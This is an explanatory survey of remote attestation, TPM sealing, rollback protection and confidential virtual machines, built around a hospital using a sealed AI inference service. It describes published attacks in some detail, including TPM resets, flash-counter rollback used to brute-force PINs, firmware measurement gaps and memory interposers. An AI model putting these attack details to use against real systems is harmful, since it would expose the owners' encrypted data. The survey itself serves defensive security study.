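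It is harder to establish that the measured software is still running. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol for attesting applications, assumes that no attacker can modify the Linux kernel after boot. IMA keeps measuring new programs, but it measures files, so it misses attacks that change only memory. In experiments on Keylime and IMA that *PRA-TLS* cites, Ruffin and colleagues found five weaknesses that let attackers evade detection, and unexpected system updates caused false alarms. A sealed service can reduce the risk by shipping without a remote shell and blocking new software from loading, as Apple's does, but a flaw in the inference server could still let an attacker in.

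### Incomplete measurements

The assumption that everything relevant is measured failed in EDK II, a widely used open-source firmware. The firmware reads a disk's partition table, which lists the disk's sections, twice, using one piece of code to apply the table and another to measure it. *CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* (Suhanov, 2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a disk that the two pieces of code interpret differently. The TPM then records the expected layout while the machine uses the attacker's. No unexpected program has to run, so the other registers can still hold their expected values.

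Suhanov reported the flaw in December 2024 and still knew of no fix when publishing it in May 2026. Amazon Linux's notice *CVE-2024-13745* (2026), dated the same day, listed a fix as pending. Suhanov proposes that the firmware use the same code for both tasks, or that the measuring code apply stricter checks and stop if anything is wrong. The flaw is most serious for systems whose security depends on the disk layout, which can include those with TPM-based disk encryption.

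A verifier can also overlook a measurement that the machine took correctly. AWS (2025) introduced attestation for its virtual machines, using software images whose reference values customers can compute in advance. The boot program in such an image contains the kernel and its start-up options, which include a hash that protects the rest of the disk. According to OSV's *nitro-tpm-pcr-compute may allow kernel command line modification by an account operator* (2025), if secure boot was off, an administrator of the customer's account could add options that disabled this protection.

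PCR 4 stayed the same after such a change. PCR 12 recorded the added options, but the tool that computed reference values omitted it, so a policy based on the tool's output could accept the altered machine. Version 1.1.0 of the tool added PCR 12. Customers can also turn on secure boot and check PCR 7. In the hospital's case, the administrator would work for the AI company and would be an insider whom a sealed service should lock out.

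### What TPMSpy found in real systems

The event log can't be used to check whether systems measure what their documentation promises, because the system under test writes the log. To obtain an independent record, Lacko and Švenda (2026), in *TPMSpy*, ran operating systems in virtual machines connected to a software TPM and built a tool that copied every command and reply between the two. They compared these copies with the event log and with the documentation of systemd, which starts the services on most major Linux distributions. They tested systemd versions 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025, booting each one 1,000 times, and also looked at Fedora, Ubuntu and Windows 11.

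In most cases the behaviour matched the documentation. One exception was systemd's boot loader. It could measure the kernel's start-up options into PCR 8 from 2016, but the documentation first mentioned this in 2021. Version 251 moved the measurement to PCR 12. A verifier would have had to investigate the unexplained value in the older versions and change its policy for version 251.

Lacko and Švenda found a more serious problem when they enabled disk encryption and bundled the kernel with its start-up files. Some measurements, including the one for the disk's encryption key, reached the TPM but were missing from the main event log because systemd and IMA had written them to separate files. A verifier that receives only the main log can't reproduce the affected registers, so it may reject an unaltered machine. On Fedora 43, two measurements that the researchers expected from the documentation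 did not appear at all.

Lacko and Švenda found no single pattern across systems and recommend analysing each one separately. Developers can use TPMSpy to find all the logs a system keeps and tell verifiers where they are. However, TPMSpy can't detect a program that the system never measured, because no command reaches the TPM, so its results don't establish that these systems measure everything they run. Lacko and Švenda suggest closing this gap by analysing source code or by checking that the system measures every piece of code it loads into memory. TPMSpy also needs an honest host, so it helps developers test their systems but would not help a hospital catch a dishonest cloud company.

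### Registers that reset without the machine

In *Not Discrete Enough*, Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025) showed that registers can reset while the machine keeps running. They tested a Lenovo laptop and a desktop with an ASRock motherboard, each with a separate TPM chip. Both used Windows 11's default disk encryption, in which the TPM releases the disk key automatically if the registers have the right values.

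With less than ten minutes of physical access per machine and an operating system of their own, the researchers reset each TPM independently of the computer and recreated the record of a normal Windows start. The TPM then released the key, and they could read and change everything on the disk. They report that the attack also works against Linux disk encryption. The same weakness undermines remote attestation, because the TPM would put a genuine signature on false register values.

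Bernhard Kauer found in 2004 that an earlier generation of TPMs could be reset separately from the rest of the machine, and Werling and colleagues reproduced the attack on current hardware. Encrypting the link doesn't prevent the attack, because the attacker can open a valid encrypted session with the chip after the reset. Firmware passwords are easy to bypass. Hiding the registers and the log from the operating system would only slow an attacker and would deprive verifiers of evidence they need.

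Werling and colleagues recommend adding a PIN or password to existing machines and building the TPM into the processor or chipset of new ones. A PIN is practical for a laptop but not for a data centre server that has to restart unattended, so a cloud service would need the built-in TPM.

The experiment is strong evidence against relying on a separate chip alone, although it covered only two machines with the same model of TPM. Some motherboards may reset the chip only when the rest of the system resets too. The evidence that built-in TPMs are safer is weaker. Werling and colleagues argue that built-in TPMs expose less to an attacker, but acknowledge earlier work that broke the one in AMD processors by manipulating the voltage, even when the owner had set a PIN.

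### Separate, firmware and virtual TPMs

A firmware TPM runs inside the main processor or its chipset. A virtual TPM is a program that accepts the same commands as a physical TPM, and a cloud company can give each virtual machine its own. They differ mainly in who could falsify the record:

| Kind of TPM | Who must be trusted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate chip | TPM maker, and everyone with physical access | Exposed link and independent reset |
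| Firmware TPM | Processor maker | Flaws in the processor's security firmware, and voltage attacks |
| Virtual, run by the host | Cloud company | The operator controls the program that keeps the record |
| Virtual, inside a confidential virtual machine | Processor maker, and authors of the virtual TPM | Loses its keys at restart in Narayanan and colleagues' design |

When the host runs the virtual TPM, the guarantee does not cover a malicious operator who controls the hypervisor, the attacker that the hospital most needs to resist. That operator could change the registers or use the attestation key to sign false ones. The hospital can still use the TPM's evidence to check for tampering by the AI company's own administrators, who do not control the host.

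BlindLlama, an early attempt at a private language model service that is now mainly of historical interest, used virtual TPMs in this way. According to BlindLlama's *Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs)*, the machine first measured its firmware and operating system as usual. The service then added hashes of its server code, the model weights and its TLS certificate, which contains the public key for the encrypted connection. Before connecting, the user's software checked the attestation key's certificate chain, the signature on the quote and finally the hashes.

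Measuring the TLS certificate tied the connection to the attested machine, so an operator could not present its own certificate with another machine's quote. The hash of the weights let users check which model was running but did not hide the weights. BlindLlama's certificate check could not prove that the attestation key belonged to a genuine Azure TPM, because Microsoft Azure did not then provide a signed endorsement of the key.

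Amazon's virtual TPM once had the same gap. Constellation's developers, whose software uses measured boot on cloud machines, wrote that they had to "blindly trust the key". AWS has since launched an attestation service in which the Nitro hypervisor signs the statement of register values. AWS's key management service can restrict the use of keys to machines with approved values. Customers can now verify their own machines' configuration, but they still depend on AWS's hypervisor to report it accurately.

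Narayanan and colleagues removed the cloud company from this chain by putting the virtual TPM inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor's signed report covers only the software present at launch, but *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that a full virtual machine keeps changing as it loads kernels, drivers and programs. A virtual TPM can record these later changes.

One virtual TPM design uses AMD processors, which divide a confidential virtual machine into four privilege levels. The virtual TPM runs at the highest level, where neither the host nor the machine's own operating system can tamper with it. At each boot it creates a new endorsement key from the processor's random number generator. A manufacturer cannot certify this key in advance, so the virtual TPM requests a report, signed by the processor, that contains the key's hash.

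The hospital's verifier checks AMD's signature, the measurement of the virtual TPM's code and the privilege level that requested the report. If all three are correct, the endorsement key belongs to an unaltered virtual TPM on a genuine AMD processor. The verifier can then request quotes as usual. Narayanan and colleagues demonstrated the whole procedure with Keylime, changing little more than its endorsement key check.

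The hospital no longer has to trust the cloud company's software, but it does have to trust AMD's hardware and the virtual TPM's code. Narayanan and colleagues assume there are no bugs in the cryptographic library or the Microsoft reference TPM code they built on. They also exclude some side channels and attacks that exploit memory errors in the running system.

The virtual TPM saves nothing when the machine stops, so an operator has no stored keys to steal or replace with an older copy. It also can't preserve a secret across a restart, which means the AI company would need another way to recover the key to any weights it keeps encrypted on disk.

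## Storage that opens only in an approved state

When a service restarts, it has to recover the key to its encrypted disk without an administrator typing it in. If the key is stored unencrypted beside the data, anyone who copies the disk can read everything. Sealing avoids both problems by tying the key to one TPM and to the measurements in its registers.

### Sealing and unsealing step by step

To seal a secret, the TPM encrypts it, protects it against changes and attaches a condition for its release. The condition is a single hash, called the **policy digest**. The TPM returns a sealed blob and keeps no copy. Software can store the blob anywhere, as Zhao, Choi and colleagues (2019) point out in *One-Time Programs made Practical*.

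The AI company can work out the policy digest in advance from the register values that its approved software should produce. The digest starts at zero, and each condition extends it in much the same way as measurements extend a PCR. For a condition on registers, the TPM source code published by Android uses the rule

policy_new = H(policy_old || command || selection || H(values))

where *command* is the number of the TPM command that checks registers, *selection* lists the chosen registers and *values* are their contents.

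The toy hash from the boot example, which takes the remainder after dividing by 97, works here too. The approved software left the register at 85. Suppose that the command has the number 17 and the register is number 04. The joined number is 00170485, which gives a policy digest of 56, and the AI company seals its disk key with that digest. After a restart, unsealing takes four steps:

1. The start-up software opens a policy session in the TPM. The session has its own running digest, which starts at zero.
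2. The software asks the TPM to check register 04. The TPM reads the register and extends the session digest with what it finds.
3. The software presents the sealed blob, and the TPM compares the session digest with the policy digest attached to the blob.
4. If the two match, the TPM decrypts the key and returns it. If they differ, it returns an error.

With the approved software, the session digest is 56 and the TPM releases the key. The altered boot loader left the register at 88, which gives a digest of 59, so the TPM doesn't release the key. The software can't supply 85 instead, because the TPM reads the register itself. The TPM accepts values from the caller only in a trial session, which can compute a digest but can't unseal anything.

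Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019) explains how to combine conditions. Two conditions that must both hold, such as a register value and a PIN, extend the session digest one after the other, and the order matters. When any one of several conditions is enough, the software gives the TPM a list of up to eight digests. If the session digest is on the list, the TPM replaces it with a hash of the whole list. Two levels of such lists allow 64 alternatives.

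The AI company also has to choose its registers carefully. A register that nothing extends has the same value whichever software runs, so sealing to it adds no protection. In a Fedora bug report, *Full disk encryption bypass on systems using TPM*, errorteapot (2026) complained that a common Linux tool accepts PCR 15 without a warning, although nothing extends it by default.

Sealing needs no verifier because the TPM checks the machine's state locally, and the hospital learns nothing from the check. The TPM has no control over the key after releasing it, so a flaw in the approved software can still expose the key.

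### From the sealed key to the weights

TPMs are slow at encryption, and a large model's weights may fill a terabyte. The AI company therefore seals only a short secret and uses it to unlock a faster key. With LUKS, the usual disk encryption system on Linux, the chain is

sealed blob → passphrase → master key → weights and user data

von Bomhard, Ahlborn and colleagues (2018), in *The Trusted Server*, describe the middle of this chain. The disk begins with a header of eight slots, each of which can hold a copy of the master key encrypted with a passphrase. The start-up software decrypts one copy and keeps the master key in working memory. The processor then decrypts data as it reads them and encrypts them as it writes, so the disk only ever contains ciphertext.

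The chain lets the AI company change the release conditions by replacing one small blob, without changing the terabyte of weights. However, every filled slot provides another way to open the disk. Administrators often keep a recovery passphrase in one of them, and anyone who knows it can open the disk without the TPM. A sealed service therefore has to leave the spare slots empty, so the stored data can't be recovered if the motherboard dies. The AI company has other copies of its weights, but the hospital's saved summaries would be lost.

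A blob also opens on only one machine, so a service needs a separate blob for each machine. This is one reason large services often fetch their keys from a remote broker instead.

### Secrecy, integrity and freshness

Disk encryption keeps the weights secret, but an operator can still change the encrypted data. Ordinary disk encryption stores each block in the same amount of space as the original, which leaves no room for a check value. If the operator alters some ciphertext, the machine decrypts it to random-looking numbers and reports no error. The model might then write bad summaries without anyone knowing why.

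A **hash tree** detects such changes. The Linux feature dm-verity splits a read-only disk into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes groups of those hashes until a single root hash remains. The toy hash can build a tree over four blocks of weights containing the numbers 2041, 5310, 1297 and 6650:

| Level | Numbers to hash | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 2041, 5310, 1297, 6650 | 04, 72, 36, 54 |
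| Pairs | 0472, 3654 | 84, 65 |
| Root | 8465 | 26 |

If the operator changes 1297 to 1298, the block's hash becomes 37, the pair's becomes 68 and the root becomes 29 instead of 26. The kernel can check that block without reading the other three, because it needs only the block itself, its neighbour's hash (54) and the hash of the other pair (84).

Real trees are wider, since a 4-kilobyte block has room for 128 SHA-256 hashes. A terabyte of weights, about 244 million blocks, therefore needs a tree only four levels deep, so the kernel can check each block as the inference server loads it, without first hashing the whole terabyte.

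The check is reliable only if the root hash is authentic. The AI company can put the root hash in the kernel's start-up options, which the machine measures at boot. An operator who replaces both the weights and the root hash then changes the value in a TPM register, so the TPM does not release the disk key. The hash tree does not keep the weights secret, so confidential weights also need encryption.

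A fixed root doesn't work for the hospital's saved summaries, because every new summary would change it. The service can instead use authenticated encryption, which adds to each record a check value that an operator can't forge without the key.

Encryption and check values do not ensure freshness, which means that the data are the latest version. If the operator restores yesterday's disk in full, its records still have valid check values, and a summary that the hospital deleted this morning would reappear.

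### Updates that lock the data

Suppose the AI company patches a security flaw in its kernel. The new kernel has a different hash, so the register ends at a different value and the TPM refuses to release the disk key. Sealing can't distinguish a patch from an attack. The company has three main options:

| The key opens for | After a patch | Who can admit new software |
|---|---|---|
| Exact register values | The data stay locked | Nobody |
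| Any values that an authority has signed | The authority signs the new values | Whoever holds the signing key |
| Old and new values, after re-sealing | The data open if the prediction was right | The software running before the update, and whoever controls it |

Sealing to exact measurement values gives the strongest protection and suits data that the service can tolerate losing. For model weights, the AI company can deliver the key again when the old sealed blob no longer unseals.

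With signed values, the company seals the key to an authority's public key rather than to particular measurements. The authority signs a policy digest for each approved version. To unseal the key, the TPM first checks the registers as before, then confirms that the authority signed the resulting digest, as described in tpm2-tools' *tpm2_policyauthorize(1)*. The manual for systemd's enrolment tool gives the example of a vendor that signs a policy with each kernel update, so that users' secrets open under any kernel the vendor has signed.

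Letting a signer approve new software versions is convenient, but it gives the signer the power to open the data. If the AI company holds the signing key, it can approve a version that copies out the hospital's summaries, and the TPM will release the disk key to that version. If the cloud company holds the signing key, it can copy out the weights in the same way. A thief needs both the signing key and control of a machine, but a malicious operator already controls the machine. The TPM standard also allows a policy to require a signed authorisation from another party, so an auditor could have a veto but would have to take part in approvals.

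Where the signing key is stored also matters. *Dropping pcr-oracle in user space Full Disk Encryption* (Planas, 2026) describes how the Linux distribution openSUSE could keep the key on the encrypted disk, so that the machine could sign policies for its own updates. That works well for a laptop, but on a rented server, an intruder who gained full control of the running system could sign a policy for any software and regain access later.

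Re-sealing avoids a permanent signing key. Before the update, the running software still has the disk key and can compute the register values that the next version will produce. For example, a systemd tool calculates the expected value of PCR 11 from a new kernel image and its accompanying files. The software then seals the key to a list of alternatives. In the toy example, a new kernel that will leave the register at 31 has the policy digest 02. The hash of the list (56, 02) is 73, and a blob with that digest opens under either kernel. After a successful restart, the new version should seal the key to 02 alone.

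If the prediction fails, the data stay locked. To lower this risk, systemd's prediction tool leaves out any register whose value it can't fully explain from the event log. Firmware updates are harder to predict, so systemd's developers recommend removing the firmware from the policy before an update and restoring it afterwards. A service locks the policy to the new firmware automatically at boot. Until then, the policy doesn't check the firmware, so an operator who installed altered firmware during that period might have it accepted.

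Re-sealing also requires deciding who can tell the running software which version comes next. An administrator who can do this has the same power as a signer. A sealed service has to build its rule for accepting new versions into the approved software, for instance by requiring the AI company's signature and an entry in a public log. The company then still approves each version, but it can't do so in secret.

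### Why an old blob still opens

Even if the AI company replaces the old blob on the disk after the update, the operator may have kept a copy. The TPM does not record which blobs are current. If the operator restores the old blob together with the old kernel, the registers return to their old values, the digests match and the TPM releases the key.

Planas describes an attack that gets around a signed policy by restoring old start-up files. The policy file, the kernel and the other start-up files are on an unencrypted part of the disk, so an attacker can copy them, wait until someone publishes a flaw in that kernel, and then put the old copies back. Because the signature is still valid, the TPM unlocks the disk for a kernel that the attacker now knows how to break. The owner could prevent this by making a new signing key and enrolling every device again, which Planas considers far from ideal.

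openSUSE's newer method keeps the policy in the TPM's **non-volatile memory**, a small store that survives a loss of power. An update overwrites the policy there, so restoring old files on the disk has no effect. The method needs a TPM feature that entered the standard in 2016, and openSUSE had fallen back on signed policies for older chips. A recovery PIN protects the stored policy. In a sealed service nobody should know that PIN, because whoever does can write an old policy back.

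Protecting the policy stops a return to old software, but the operator can still restore old data under the current software. A **monotonic counter**, which can go up but never down, lets the service detect this. Suppose the counter is at 41. When the service saves the hospital's summaries, it raises the counter to 42 and writes 42 into the authenticated data. If the operator later restores the copy marked 41, the service rejects it because its number doesn't match the counter. The TPM can also enforce this itself, because a key sealed under a policy that requires the counter to be 42 can't be unsealed once the counter reaches 43.

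A crash between raising the counter and writing the data leaves their version numbers mismatched. If the service raises the counter from 41 to 42 first, the only copy on disk is still numbered 41, and the service rejects its own latest data. If it writes the data first, the copy is numbered 42 while the counter is still at 41, and the service needs a safe rule for accepting that copy.

Zhao and colleagues faced the same choice when they built a computer that would run a program on only one input, such as a private genetic test that a company sells to a customer. They put a single flag in non-volatile memory that only the approved program could read or write. The company's secret data stayed on the ordinary disk, sealed but without replay protection, because the flag prevented a second run. The program sets the flag before it starts work, so if it crashes halfway through, the customer may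 get no result. Zhao and colleagues accepted this risk to ensure that the program never runs twice.

### *Hello Again* and the TPM's own memory

A counter in the TPM helps only if nobody can roll back the TPM. Separate TPM chips have their own non-volatile memory, but firmware TPMs store their data on the motherboard's flash chip, next to the firmware. The processor encrypts this data and protects it against changes, but an attacker with a flash programmer can copy the encrypted data and write it back later.

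Many newer machines therefore use a flash chip with its own monotonic counters. The processor raises a counter when it saves the TPM's state. When the processor later reads the counter, the chip signs the value with a secret key that the two share. *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026) is the first practical security analysis of these counters in ordinary PCs. It covers nine computers and flash chips from three manufacturers, and reports two serious flaws.

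- **Leaked keys:** Winbond's chips reveal the key that signs the counter values if an attacker briefly cuts their voltage at the right moment. The attack takes about a second. The attacker can then forge an answer with any counter value.
- **Unchecked increments:** AMD's processors tell the chip to raise the counter but don't read it afterwards to confirm that it rose. The attacker's circuit board, placed between the processor and the chip, blocks the command and reports success. The chip signs only counter values, so the false report needs no signature.

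The researchers needed neither flaw on two AMD desktops that had no such flash chip. Writing an old copy of the flash memory back returned the TPM to its old state. This simple attack failed on three Intel machines without the chip, probably because Intel's processors have their own counter.

To show the consequences, the researchers attacked the TPM's limit on wrong PIN guesses. The TPM counts failures in its non-volatile memory and locks after 32, so restoring an old copy of that memory resets the count. On an AMD laptop, they could try every four-digit Windows Hello PIN in at most 40 hours, compared with 69 days under Microsoft's documented limits. On an Intel laptop with a Winbond chip, the maximum time to guess a six-digit disk encryption PIN fell from 19 years to 20 days. A microcontroller costing about $5 controlled the attack.

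Even with only valid requests, the counter on chips from all three manufacturers returned to zero after about 4.3 billion increments, which took four to six weeks of continuous requests. Macronix, one of the manufacturers, replied that reaching that point would take about 680 years at the minimum update interval, but an attacker who can send valid requests has no reason to keep to that interval.

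By November 2026 no manufacturer had committed to fixing the underlying flaws. Microsoft said it would raise its recommended minimum length for Hello PINs to six digits. Werling and colleagues think AMD can fix its flaw with new firmware that reads the counter after each increment, but Winbond needs to change its hardware. They advise Intel to go back to its own counter on affected machines.

For a sealed AI service, the study weakens the case for built-in firmware TPMs, which Werling's earlier work on separate chips had supported. Firmware TPMs probably keep stored policies and a service's own counters in the same memory as the failure count. The researchers demonstrated the attack only on the failure count, but it would probably roll back the policies and counters too. If so, a technician at the cloud company could restore an old kernel, the old policy that approved it and an old copy of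 the disk.

The attack needs physical access, and in most cases the attacker has to unsolder the flash chip. The tests covered laptops, desktops and one small PC, but no servers. Rolling back the TPM doesn't decrypt anything by itself. If the AI company sealed its key to register values without a PIN, the attacker still has to start software that the policy approves and find a flaw in it.

An operator who runs a virtual TPM on the host can roll back its counter more easily, because the TPM's memory is data on the operator's own disk. The hospital can avoid depending on any of these counters by recording the latest version number itself and rejecting any older version.

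### Three designs for user data

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to store no user data. Apple's stateless computation, described earlier, works this way. Help Net Security's *Apple extends Private Cloud Compute to third-party data centers* (2026) reports that on Google's machines Apple also restarts the shared inference software after a short time and keeps attested keys in a separate confidential virtual machine. An operator then has no saved summaries to steal or roll back, and an update can't make them inaccessible. The service still needs integrity and version control for its software and weights. It also keeps no history, so the hospital has to send the relevant parts again with each request.

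Von Bomhard and colleagues designed the Trusted Server in 2018 so that institutions could analyse identifiable patient data without trusting the system administrator. It keeps data on disk for as long as the machine runs, using LUKS encryption but no TPM.

In its basic form, the server reads a passphrase from an unencrypted file at start-up, loads the master key into memory and then erases every key slot on the disk. It can go on working, but after a restart nobody can open the disk. However, an administrator who had saved a copy of the header beforehand could restore the slots. The full design therefore seals a physical server first and then a virtual machine with its own disk:

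1. A physical server starts from one disk, removes its user accounts and remote shell, and erases that disk's key slots.
2. It re-encrypts a second disk under a new random master key.
3. It starts a virtual machine from the second disk, and the virtual machine erases that disk's slots too.

An administrator's old copy of the header does not contain the new master key. If the machine loses power, the data are permanently lost and the institutions have to upload them again. An operator who restores an old copy of the disk cannot decrypt it, because its key no longer exists.

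von Bomhard and colleagues claim that nobody can read or alter the data inside except by brute force, but the design doesn't support that. The master key is in ordinary memory, where a cold boot attack might recover it. Between re-encryption and erasure, the second disk's header also contains the new key, encrypted with a passphrase that the administrator knows. Someone with physical access who copied the header at that moment could open the disk later.

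Verification is the weakest part. The server publishes hashes of its files and a log of each step, and anyone can compare them with disk images prepared in advance. But an altered server could publish the expected hashes, because no hardware signs them. A confidential virtual machine could still usefully adopt the random disk key that is lost when the machine shuts down, with encrypted memory to protect the key and attestation to replace the published log.

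Google's Private AI Compute, which runs Gemini models in isolated hardware, is designed to keep the keys elsewhere so that data can remain available after a machine is gone. Until 2026, the service erased all context at the end of each task. In September, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026) announced a persistent memory layer. Help Net Security's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* describes a separate encrypted database for each user, with the keys held only on the user's devices. When a model needs the data, the device opens an encrypted channel to a TEE. The TEE decrypts the data in isolated memory, answers the request, saves any new context and encrypts everything again.

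This removes the update problem, because the stored data don't depend on any server's measurements. After a patch, the user's device checks the new software and decides whether to open the channel. Google has published a tamper-proof record of its server software for this check, along with the results of an independent audit. The user no longer relies on a TPM to guard the stored data, but does rely on the device's check and on the TEE while it runs. If a device accepts malicious software, that software can read the memory.

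Keeping the keys on the device also has drawbacks. A user who loses every device presumably loses the memory, and the assistant can't read it unless a device is connected. The keys also don't stop Google's servers from returning an older copy of the database, so the device or the TEE would have to track the version. Help Net Security adds that the uses Google describes, such as resuming a conversation on another device, are examples and not yet products. Slides published by USENIX (2026) list private storage and a user-controlled encryption key as features of a similar design called Private Verifiable Compute.

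The hospital already keeps its summaries in its own patient records, so a service that stores nothing would meet its needs. If it wanted the service to keep information about a patient between visits, it could adopt Google's arrangement and hold the keys on its own computers. The weights need a different solution, because every machine uses the same ones and the AI company can't let its customers hold the key that decrypts them.

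## Confidential virtual machines

Sealed storage protects the weights only until a machine decrypts them. After that, a confidential virtual machine has to protect the weights and the hospital's notes in working memory from the hypervisor. The two main designs for server processors are AMD's SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) and Intel's TDX (Trust Domain Extensions). In both, the hypervisor still decides when the virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets.

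### One key for each virtual machine

An AMD server chip contains a security processor, a separate computer that starts before the main cores and runs its own firmware. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain that the security processor generates a random encryption key for each virtual machine and loads it into the memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the chip and the memory modules, so data are readable inside the chip but encrypted outside it. A hypervisor that reads the virtual machine's memory gets ciphertext, because the controller applies the key only when the virtual machine itself requests the data. Each time the virtual machine hands control back to the hypervisor, the chip also encrypts the values it was processing for that virtual machine.

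Intel numbers its memory encryption keys and reserves some of the numbers for confidential virtual machines. Ordinary software, including the hypervisor, can't use the reserved numbers (Intel, 2026). They work only in a special processor mode controlled by Intel's TDX module, a piece of trusted firmware. The hardware also keeps an ownership bit for every 64-byte line of memory. If the hypervisor reads a line that belongs to a confidential virtual machine, it gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

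Both designs encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produce the same ciphertext. If a 16-byte block of memory records only whether a patient has diabetes, someone who watches that block sees only two ciphertexts and can tell whenever the answer changes. AMD's newer chips have an optional feature, ciphertext hiding, that keeps the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory.

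### Who decides where a page is

A hypervisor that can't read a virtual machine's memory might still tamper with it. The hypervisor normally maps each address the virtual machine uses to a page of physical memory, usually 4 kilobytes in size. It could swap one page for another, restore an old copy, map two addresses to the same page, or fill a page with random bytes. Earlier generations of AMD's confidential virtual machines had no defence against these attacks.

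SEV-SNP adds the Reverse Map Table, which has a 16-byte entry for every page of physical memory. The table takes up about 3.9 gigabytes for a terabyte of memory. Each entry records which virtual machine owns the page, the address where the page should appear in that virtual machine, and whether the virtual machine has accepted it. The processor checks the table whenever a virtual machine uses its private memory and whenever the hypervisor tries to write to a page.

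Suppose the inference server stores a note at its address 10, which maps to physical page 500. A malicious hypervisor then remaps address 10 to page 900. The hardware permits this but always marks the new entry as not yet accepted, so the next read of address 10 raises an exception inside the virtual machine. The guest kernel, which runs inside the virtual machine, has already accepted address 10, so it should stop. If it accepted the address again instead, the hypervisor could switch between the two pages at will. The protection therefore depends on the AI company's kernel as well as on AMD's chip.

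Intel's TDX module, instead of the hypervisor, manages the page tables that map addresses to physical memory. The module encrypts these tables with the virtual machine's own key. The hypervisor can request changes to them but can't make them itself.

### One report, from launch to signature

The hospital can't see any of these mechanisms from outside, so it relies on a signed report. On an AMD machine, the report comes about as follows:

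1. **Launch.** The hypervisor hands the initial contents of the virtual machine to the security processor, page by page. The security processor extends a running digest with each page, much as a TPM extends a register:

   digest_new = H(digest_old || H(page) || address || type || permissions)

Here H is SHA-384, and the last digest is the launch measurement. Changing a byte, an address or the loading order changes the measurement.
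2. **Request.** The hospital sends a nonce. The inference server creates a key pair for the connection and fills the report's one free field, which is 64 bytes long, with a 32-byte SHA-256 hash of the public key and the 32-byte nonce.
3. **Delivery.** The virtual machine sends the request through the hypervisor, encrypted with a key that it shares with the security processor, so the hypervisor cannot read or alter it.
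4. **Signature.** The security processor adds the launch measurement, its firmware versions and the machine's settings, then signs the report, which is about a kilobyte long.
5. **Verification.** The hospital's verifier follows AMD's certificate chain to the key of the individual chip that signed the report.

The chip derives its signing key from its firmware versions and secrets fused into it at the factory. Updating the firmware therefore changes the key, and the old key can't produce a valid signature for the new version.

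The launch measurement usually covers the virtual machine's own firmware, its kernel, the kernel's start-up files and options, and the processor's initial state. To cover whatever loads later from disk or over the network, the AI company needs a root hash in the kernel options or a virtual TPM, as described earlier.

A genuine signature and the right measurement are not enough to accept a report. The verifier has to check at least these fields:

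| Field | What to require | What a wrong value may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Launch measurement | The reference value | The machine started other software |
| Caller-supplied field | The hash of the connection's key, and the nonce | The report is old or comes from another machine |
| Debug bit | Off | The host can read the memory in the clear |
| Reported firmware version | At least the version that fixes known flaws | The operator is running vulnerable firmware |
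| Platform information | The settings that the hospital's policy demands | A protection is switched off |
| Chip identifier | A machine at a known site | The chip is in an attacker's hands |

Debug mode lets developers inspect a virtual machine from the host. A machine in debug mode can run the approved software and produce a genuine signed report even though the cloud company can read the data it processes.

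The verifier should apply its firmware minimum to the version from which the chip derived its signing key. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*, a bulletin on a flaw fixed in late 2025, gives the lowest safe firmware value as 0x1D for EPYC 7003 processors, 0x1C for the 8004 and 9004 series and 0x5 for the 9005 series. The minimum therefore has to depend on the processor series. The latest report format also lists which fixes are active, so the verifier doesn't need to infer them from the version number.

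The platform information includes whether hyperthreading, which lets one core run two streams of instructions at once, is on. StackWarp, an attack from January 2026, lets a malicious hypervisor disturb a program inside the virtual machine, but only if hyperthreading is on. According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack can recover a private key from a single faulty signature. AMD had already issued updates in July and October 2025. A cautious hospital can also require the operator to turn hyperthreading off.

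These checks do not help if an attacker has the chip's secrets. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which EPYC 7003 processors derive their signing keys. Anyone who has this secret can forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chip. AMD patched the vulnerability, but a verifier can't tell from a report whether someone extracted the secret earlier, so the safest policy may be to reject reports from that processor generation.

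TDX reports also carry a launch measurement, and a debug flag controls whether the host may inspect the virtual machine. Firmware versions matter just as much. Intel (2026) released updates in August for high-severity flaws in the TDX module, and *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reported critical flaws in Intel's TDX software three months later.

### The missing guarantee of freshness

Like stored data, working memory needs freshness. If the TDX module clears a page but the write never reaches the memory module, the old ciphertext remains at the right address and under the right key, so it decrypts without an error. The ownership records don't reveal the problem, because no page has moved.

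A hash tree over the memory, with its root inside the processor, would detect the stale data, but it would add a lot of overhead because working memory changes constantly. A terabyte contains about 15.6 billion 64-byte lines. With eight hashes to a group, the tree would be 12 levels deep, and a single write could require an update at every level. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) explains that Intel and AMD left out freshness protection so that their designs could handle large cloud workloads.

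Asad and colleagues describe SEV-SNP as guaranteeing that a virtual machine always reads the value it last wrote or gets an error. This is meant to protect against the hypervisor, which can't write to the page holding that value, but it doesn't hold against someone who interferes with the memory hardware. Intel's technical paper states the same limit for TDX, claiming protection from replay by software but not by physical attack.

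### Attacks that need physical access

Several research teams have broken these designs since the autumn of 2025. The table lists the access each attack needs, because this access largely determined how the vendors replied.

| Attack | Access needed | Affected designs | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical access and control of the host | SEV-SNP and Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Out of scope |
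| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical access | SEV-SNP, TDX and SGX, with DDR5 memory | Out of scope |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of the host and its BIOS | SEV-SNP | Firmware update |
| Staleus (August 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | In scope, advisory issued |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Brief physical access and control of the host | TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, with DDR5 memory | Out of scope |
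| Mior (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS | SEV-SNP | Firmware update |
| Skyfall (November 2026) | Control of the hypervisor | SEV-SNP | Microcode and firmware updates |

SGX is an older Intel technology that protects part of an application instead of a whole virtual machine. DDR4 and DDR5 are successive generations of memory module, and cloud servers now mostly use DDR5. All three physical attacks use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module.

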